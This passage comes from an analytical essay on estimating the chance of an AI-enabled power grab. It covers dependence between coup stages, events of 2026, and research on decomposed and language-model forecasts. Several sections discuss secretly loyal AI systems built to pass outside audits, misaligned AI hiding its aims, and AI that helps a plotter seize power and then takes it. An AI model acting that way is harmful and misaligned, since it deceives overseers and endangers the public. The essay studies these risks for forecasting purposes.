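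We can check the LEAP figures for dependence between countries. If each of the eight democracies had an independent 12% chance of turning authoritarian, there would be a 25% chance of losing at least two and a 6% chance of losing at least three. The panel's answers were almost the same. We might have expected more dependence, because an American dictatorship could weaken democracy among its allies, and surveillance tools that work in one country can work in another. But the forecasts assume rapid progress, which already removes one of the main sources of dependence. Rounded medians are too coarse to show whether the experts overlooked the remaining dependence.

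| Source | Outcome | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years | None stated | 10% |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence this century, with alignment solved | 23% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Catastrophe from misuse of AI | None stated | 8% |
| Workshop | US government leads the project that builds the first system to speed up AI research tenfold | First built in the United States by 2035 | 34% |
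| LEAP experts | At least two of eight large democracies turn authoritarian by 2040 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 25% |

Only Davidson's figure is a probability of an AI power grab. The table therefore does not show a range of expert opinion on how likely one is, and averaging its last column would be meaningless.

### How the stages affect one another

The invented power grab had four stages: a project gains a large lead in AI (A), a few people control it without effective checks (B), they try to seize power (C), and they succeed and keep it (D). The links between each pair of stages can raise or lower the overall probability.

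A large lead tends to give the leader unchecked control, because outsiders can no longer tell what it is doing. Davidson thinks a company could teach a secretly loyal AI system to pass the tests outside auditors use, while keeping more sophisticated tests for itself. But a lead may also cause the government to intervene. The workshop's participants thought fear of China might prompt a government project, unless AI advanced too quickly for the government to act. Such a project would not necessarily make B more or less likely. Davidson thinks a well-designed one could be safer than current arrangements, and that several regulated projects would be safer still.

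A and B can also share a cause. Filan suggested that employees who move between AI companies stop any one company from getting far ahead and make plots harder to keep secret. If one company did pull far ahead, its staff might have stopped moving and talking, perhaps because AI had replaced many of them, which would be a reason to raise the estimate of B.

The effect of a lead on the decision to attempt a power grab is harder to judge. Better odds make an attempt more tempting, but the technology that improves the odds may also frighten the people who control it. As Filan put it to Davidson, an AI system that can hide its loyalty to a company from the rest of the world might also be hiding its own aims from the company. An executive who was 95% sure that it wasn't would still face a 5% chance of causing an AI takeover. Heads of AI companies already seem to live comfortably, so they may have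 less reason to take that risk.

Davidson wasn't convinced, arguing that a company that considers a system safe enough to sell is unlikely to think it much more dangerous after adding a secret loyalty. He did accept that plotters would want to get their AI into the military sooner than they otherwise would, and that executives who worried about misalignment would hesitate. That worry should be strongest if the lead came from sudden progress that left little time for testing. Gaining the lead quickly (A) might therefore make an attempt to seize power (C) less likely, while making any attempt more likely to succeed.

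A lead helps an attempt succeed mainly by removing rivals who could stop it. Davidson gives the example of two companies whose AI systems check each other for secret loyalties. One company's system might control a military robot while the other's could shut it down, so compromising one system would not be enough. A secret loyalty at one company is also little reason to suspect one at the other. The executive route depends less on A. If several companies are equally advanced, each may be in a weak position to refuse a president who demands AI without safeguards.

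Unchecked control makes an attempted power grab more likely because it creates the opportunity, and because people can get used to taking a little more power at a time. But people who already get their way, like the executives in 80,000 Hours' fictional scenario, have less need to seize power. This negative dependence makes a power grab less likely without making AI power concentration less likely.

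Control is linked to success because it could reduce the plotters' need for other people's help. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, writes that autocrats choose loyal mediocrities, and so govern badly, because capable subordinates are best placed to overthrow them. He and Bruce Schneier argue that AI could help a ruler watch subordinates more closely or replace them. If so, control without checks would make D more likely than the history of dictatorships suggests.

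An AI system might refuse to help with a power grab. Some developers' policies forbid assisting an illegitimate concentration of power, according to *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how much language models help users who want to shift power. Refusals could stop an outsider or a junior employee, but they are a much weaker obstacle to the people in stage B, who may be able to retrain the model. A forecaster who based the chance of refusal on how public chatbots behave would therefore be estimating the wrong conditional probability.

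An overly obedient AI system could also cause trouble for a new ruler. In his interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson agreed that an extremely loyal system might endorse whatever a dictator says, even when that is against the dictator's interests. Such a system might help someone win power and then lose it, which is one reason to separate winning power from keeping it in stage D.

C and D are closely linked in traditional coups. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that plotters win by convincing soldiers that the coup has already succeeded. Few soldiers want to fight one another, so most will join whichever side they expect to win. That is why plotters seize radio stations, and why a small part of an army can defeat a larger part whose members don't know that they agree with each other.

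*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) contains a mathematical version of this idea. A regime has some strength θ that nobody observes exactly. Each person receives an imperfect signal of it and joins the attack if the signal is below a cut-off, *x*\*. The regime falls if the share of people attacking is at least θ. The strongest regime that can fall has a strength θ\* that satisfies

Φ((x\* − θ\*) / σ) = θ\*,

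where σ measures how unreliable the signals are and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, gives the share of people whose signals are below the cut-off. With σ at 0.2, a cut-off of 0.5 means that regimes up to a strength of 0.5 can fall. If people become bolder and the cut-off rises to 0.6, regimes up to about 0.57 can fall. The same boldness produces more participants and more successes, so it would be wrong to estimate C and D as if they had nothing to do with each other.

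If militaries relied on obedient AI systems, a coup's success would depend less on what soldiers believed and more on who had trained the systems. Davidson suggested on AXRP that a plotter might need only 10% of military AI systems to be secretly loyal, provided that the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Past success rates for coups would then be a poor guide to D, and much of the dependence between C and D would become dependence between B and D.

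### Power grabs and AI takeover

Davidson gives a coup and an AI takeover about 10% each, but the chance that at least one happens could be from 10% to 20%. Both need very capable AI, which makes them more likely to be possible at the same time. But a lasting human power grab also needs AI that obeys the plotters, which makes an AI takeover less likely.

A coup attempt could raise the risk of an AI takeover. Most people would oppose the plotters, who would have to rely on AI systems without enough trusted humans to supervise them. Davidson finds it very plausible that a misaligned system might encourage someone who already wanted power, help that person seize it, and take it away later. The same event could then count as both a power grab and an AI takeover, so anyone adding the two probabilities would have to count it under only one.

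If the plotters remain in charge afterwards, on the other hand, that is evidence that their AI is aligned with them. Suppose there was an 80% chance that it was aligned, and a 25% chance that a misaligned system would leave them in charge for the time being. Once they have been in charge for a while, the probability that it is aligned rises to 94%, though a 6% chance of later losing everything to the AI is not negligible. The coup may also have ended the race between companies at home, which would remove one reason for carelessness, but it wouldn't end a race with other countries.

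### What two events of 2026 change

Cotra (2026) wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading AI companies were still within a few months of each other in June. If so, stage A had not happened by then. We can learn more about stage B, the checks on whoever controls the most powerful AI, from two events later in the year.

On 12 June the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the order came shortly after the LEAP survey closed. LEAP's panel had given a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The order did not meet that condition because the models had already been released.

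The order should lower estimates of the chance that a company seizes power, because it supports the view that a company would struggle to get past its own government. It also shows that the executive branch can decide who uses the most powerful AI, which is a step towards the exclusive access that a president planning a coup would want. That is a reason to raise estimates of a presidential coup. A forecaster might reasonably change the numbers for both of these main routes and end up with almost the same total.

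On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" agreement at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the agreement leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

An agreement like this is also evidence about how the government will behave later, so a forecaster who marks stage B as passed should revise her estimates for the later stages too. But the agreement doesn't prove that the government is unwilling to restrain AI companies. For example, a forecaster might start out thinking that the government is equally likely to be willing or unwilling. If she expects a power grab 20% of the time under an unwilling government and 5% under a willing one, her overall estimate is 12.5%. She might also think that an unwilling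 government has an 80% chance of signing something like this and a willing one has a 40% chance, since voluntary rules can precede binding ones. After the signing, she should put the chance that the government is unwilling at 67% and the risk of a power grab at 15%. If she took the agreement as proof of unwillingness, she would put the risk at 20%.

Weak rules may also provoke a reaction. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from technology investors and others, set out in 2025 to discourage AI regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the fund was in trouble by October 2026. It had reported no new donations in the previous quarter, and rival funds that favour AI safety had become a major force in the midterm elections. If voters respond to weak oversight by demanding more, stage B could happen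 and then end before anyone reached stage C.

One company pulling far ahead would be a bigger change than either event. In the example with a hidden condition, passing stage A raised the probability of B from 30% to 70%. But the right adjustment would depend on how the company got its lead. If its AI had begun improving itself too quickly for anyone else to keep up, the company route would become much more likely. If the government had shut down or taken over its rivals, most of the increase in probability should go to the executive route.

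## Does breaking a forecast into stages make it more accurate?

Since at least the 1970s, researchers have compared direct estimates with estimates built from parts. Working from parts often makes estimates more accurate, sometimes much more. But most of these experiments concerned quantities that somebody could look up, such as a country's tobacco harvest, and a chain of probabilities can go wrong in different ways.

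### Quantities that people could look up

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at the Wharton business school up to five questions about quantities in the United States. About half estimated each quantity directly. The others estimated its parts, which could then be combined with simple arithmetic. For the number of packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, for example, they estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the number of packs each Polaroid owner used and the share of packs that were colour.

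The researchers scored each answer by how many times too large or too small it was. Three groups of students provided 13 comparisons between the two methods. Working from parts was significantly more accurate in nine and worse in only one. It helped most with the quantities students knew least about, such as the number of postcards Philadelphia schools sent in for a radio station's contest.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) then tested 280 people's estimates of ten quantities and got a more mixed result. Breaking an estimate into parts improved accuracy for five of the six quantities above three million, but reduced it for three of the four below five thousand.

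| Quantity | Experiment | Typical error, direct | Typical error, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| American families | 1975 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 1975 | 18 times | 7.4 times |
| Postcards in the contest | 1975 | 831 times | 148 times |
| Car accidents per year | 1994 | 93 times | 1.9 times |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 1994 | 7.8 times | 11 times |
| US presidents | 1994 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
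| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 1994 | 4.9 times | 47 times |

(The 1975 figures are medians from one of the three groups, and the 1994 figures are geometric means.)

MacGregor and Armstrong explained that the result on Argentine immigrants was bad because people were as unsure about the parts as about the total, and because their errors on the parts were not independent. Independent errors tend to cancel. If one part is 20% too high and another is 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low. But if both are 20% too high, the product is 44% too high. MacGregor repeated the warning in a 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, noting that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

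A forecaster's errors on the stages of a power grab are likely to be correlated. If she updates too little and makes stages B, C and D each 20% too low, the product of her estimates will be about half what it should be. High probabilities also leave little room for overestimates to offset underestimates. If a stage is really 90% likely, she can overestimate it by at most a ninth, but she can underestimate it by any amount.

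But direct estimates of rare events may also be biased. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to guess too low for very large numbers and too high for very small ones, such as the 1 in 100 million chance that an American will die of botulism next year. If so, breaking a forecast into stages might correct a direct estimate that was too high. However, they tested no very small quantities, so they have no evidence for this. People also disagree about whether an AI power grab is a rare event.

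The researchers also chose the parts for the participants, whereas someone estimating the chance of a power grab usually has to choose the stages themselves. Armstrong and colleagues had 11 people devise their own parts for two of the problems. This group did worse on both problems than 11 people who received a ready-made list, although with so few people the difference could have been due to chance.

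### Forecasts of real events

The Good Judgment Project provides limited evidence on whether breaking a forecast into stages makes it more accurate. Philip Tetlock, who helped run the project, advises forecasters to break hard problems into easier ones. According to a review of the project's data by the research group AI Impacts, a randomly assigned training module that took about an hour to read improved accuracy in all four years. But the module taught many things at once. When trained forecasters recorded which of its principles they had used, only comparing the question with similar past cases had a significant positive correlation with accuracy.

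The tournament's questions mostly concerned events less than a year away, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%. Success on such questions is weak evidence that forecasters can judge long chains of unlikely events. However, rounding the superforecasters' answers to the nearest five or ten percentage points (the review's author later became unsure which) made them less accurate. The best forecasters can evidently make fairly fine distinctions between probabilities, which is encouraging for staged estimates because a long list of stages requires them.

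*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, which used AI forecasters. An AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions for each of 500 questions about events in late 2025. GPT-5 researched and answered the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro read the results before forecasting the main event. The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. The sub-questions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the forecasts with sub-questions scored better 94% of the time, so luck remains a possible explanation.

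The gain came entirely from calibration. For example, events given a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. The forecasts became slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Gemini had extra research, some of it two days newer, and it never multiplied the answers to the sub-questions. The experiment is therefore evidence for thinking about the parts of a question before answering it, but not for multiplying their probabilities.

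### Choosing which events to ask about

Estimators usually pick their stages by intuition. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic method, which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe in *Conditional Trees*. Its staff interviewed 21 experts on AI or threats to humanity's survival and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named reasonably likely events along the way, often for 2030, 2050 and 2070, that would change that probability a lot. The staff turned these into 75 precise forecasting questions.

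Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction, judged how informative the questions were. They spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each shortlisted one. The researchers calculated each question's "value of information", or how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her belief about the final outcome. A question scores low if the event it describes would be alarming but is almost impossible, or is likely but would change her belief little. A score of 100% would mean that the answer removed all her uncertainty about the outcome.

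Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. The interview questions about events by 2030 were nine times as informative on average. But even the best questions were only slightly informative. The highest score was 6.3%, for a question about AI systems unintentionally killing more than a million people without an effective response. The next highest was 3.6%, for a question about AI systems keeping large numbers of people from their money, from voting or from moving freely, which could also be a sign of AI power concentration.

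A single forecaster accounted for most of that 3.6%. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance, but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The group's averages were a 16% chance of the event and a 13-fold increase in risk. Those two averages cannot both describe one person's beliefs, because the 16% of cases with the event would then contain more than twice the total risk. Individual forecasters were asked to revise their answers if their figures implied this sort of contradiction, with more risk in the cases with the event than in all cases together.

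Seven of the superforecasters later considered all 16 possible combinations of four events. By then, two of them had raised their estimates of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether the exercise or news from the intervening months caused the increases.

The study measured how informative the questions seemed, not whether they made anyone's forecasts more accurate. The scores depend on people's predictions of how they would update, and the experiments on imagined evidence suggest such predictions are often wrong. McCaslin and colleagues propose to check, when the first questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would. That would test Yudkowsky's main claim much better than anything now available.

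### Do AI forecasters follow the chain rule?

A person asked for P(A), P(B|A) and P(A and B) is likely to remember their earlier answers, but researchers can ask an AI model each question in a separate conversation. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) did this for thousands of sets of related questions and tested whether P(A) × P(B|A) equalled P(A and B). It counted a failure only when the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on 41% of the sets based on questions from forecasting platforms and 66% of those based on news articles. For chains of three events, it failed on 30% and 54% respectively.

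Models that followed the two-event rule more closely also made more accurate forecasts. The correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.92 for the platform questions and 0.71 for the news questions. The correlation is partly because better models do better on both measures.

Those models are now old, and later researchers have mostly tested simpler rules. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well at giving a broad outcome at least as high a probability as a narrower one, and at handling outcomes that exclude each other. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, studied Bayes' rule, which follows from writing the chain rule for two events in both orders:

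P(A) × P(B|A) = P(B) × P(A|B).

Researchers tested models in a made-up scientific world and supplied the probabilities. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first, while modern reasoning models calculated the exact answer. In a forecast of a power grab, a model would also have to estimate the probabilities itself, and it could still give a conditional probability inconsistent with its other estimates.

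Making forecasts consistent does not always make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's answers to fit certain rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. The answers followed those rules better afterwards, but they did not become reliably more accurate or follow other rules any better. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything satisfies several of the rules without knowing anything. (She would fail the chain-rule test, because 50% of 50% is 25%.)

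Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They used GPT-5.1 to forecast each event along with related ones, such as its opposite, its alternatives, and broader or narrower versions of it. They then trained a smaller model to produce new forecasts from all the forecasts in a group and the reasons for them. On 1,587 test questions, this reduced inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%.

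Most of the improvement came from the reasons. Without them, the improvement was only 2.7%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent numbers improved the score by a similar amount, 2.8%. An AI model without the special training removed every inconsistency but made the score 4% worse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews other evidence that training can make models' probabilities more consistent. Neither Paleka and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues used the chain rule to correct forecasts, so their results don't show whether doing so would improve a staged estimate.

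### Checks for a staged estimate

A forecaster can test her own numbers in at least five ways:

| Check | What it can catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the product with a direct estimate | Stages that do not fit her view of the whole | For AI models, Paleka and colleagues found that smaller gaps went with better forecasts |
| Merge some stages and ask again | Too little updating, middling probabilities, evidence counted twice | Carlsmith and Soares each tried it on his own estimate |
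| Describe the world in which the early stages succeeded before judging the next | Too little updating | Advice only |
| Estimate the chance that the outcome does not happen | One-sided lists, forgotten obstacles or routes | Mixed results for AI models |
| Ask for the stages in another order | Conditional probabilities that contradict each other | Advice only |

The forecaster in the hidden-condition example updated only halfway at each stage and got 5.3% instead of 16.4%. Suppose we merge her four questions into two. The first asks how likely it is that one project has a large lead and a few people control it without effective checks. The second asks how likely those people are, in that case, to try to seize power and succeed.

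The correct answers are 21% and 78%. Suppose she gets the first one right. Before supposing anything, she would also give an attempt and its success a 21% chance, so if she moves only halfway towards the correct figure, her second answer is 50%. The product is 10.4%, nearly double her first estimate of 5.3%. She still moves only halfway, but she has to imagine success only once instead of three times. The difference between the two estimates should make her suspect that she is updating too little.

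Merging stages can introduce the opposite error, because people tend to overestimate the probability that several events will all happen. If she put the first combination at 30%, she would get about 15%, which is close to the right answer but only because two mistakes cancelled.

**Changing the order.** The same forecaster gave a large lead (stage A) a 30% chance, and unchecked control by a few people (stage B) a 50% chance if A happens, which makes the chance of both 15%. She can also start with B. She gives B a 30% chance overall, and might give A a 70% chance if B happens, perhaps because she finds it easier to reason from the control back to what made it possible. Those estimates would make the chance of both 21% instead of 15%, so at least one of her four numbers would have to be wrong.

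In this example the 50% is wrong, and raising it to 70% would lift her overall estimate from 5.3% to 7.4%. But she could also remove the contradiction by lowering her 70% to 50%, which would leave the estimate at 5.3%. If she had said 50% in both orders, she would have found no contradiction. Likewise, someone who treats the four stages as independent gets 0.81% whichever comes first.

**Describing the world** is meant to make an imagined success feel more like a real one. Writing down how the project got its lead and why nobody stopped it might help a forecaster notice the hidden condition. She should describe several versions, including some where the lead is narrow or shrinking, because a single vivid story can push her estimate too high. The experiment with Clinton's results showed that just supposing something is not enough, but it did not test whether a written description would help.

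Asking forecasters for the probability that a power grab won't happen may not reveal errors in their estimate that it will. Under support theory, the probabilities people give to an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, even if both are wrong. It is more useful to list the ways a power grab might be prevented and estimate the chance that at least one of them works. If that chance is 70%, and the routes to a power grab come to 5%, the remaining 25 percentage points need an explanation. AI models that gave more consistent probabilities for an event and its opposite made more accurate forecasts on the platform questions but somewhat less accurate ones on the news questions, so this consistency was not a dependable sign of accuracy.

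### What a gap can and cannot reveal

Yuan and colleagues use an election to show that an inconsistency between forecasts doesn't reveal which of them are wrong. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second probability can't be higher than the first, and the smallest correction is to change both to 45%. This improves both forecasts if the right figures were 50% and 40%, but if they were 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

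A gap between a staged estimate and a direct one is ambiguous in the same way, because it doesn't show which estimate is wrong. The superforecasters' stage probabilities for AI takeover multiplied to 0.2%, but their direct estimate was 1%. Raising the first figure or lowering the second would satisfy the chain rule equally well. Both estimates can also be wrong, as they would be if the forecaster whose stages multiply to 5.3% gave a direct estimate of 25%. If her direct estimate were also 5.3%, the match would be falsely reassuring, because both would still be wrong.

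She can still learn from working out what her direct estimate implies about the stages. If A has a 30% chance, an overall estimate of 25% requires the other three stages to average about 94%. She can then ask whether she has good reason to be about 94% confident that people with a large lead and no effective checks would try to seize power, and that they would succeed.
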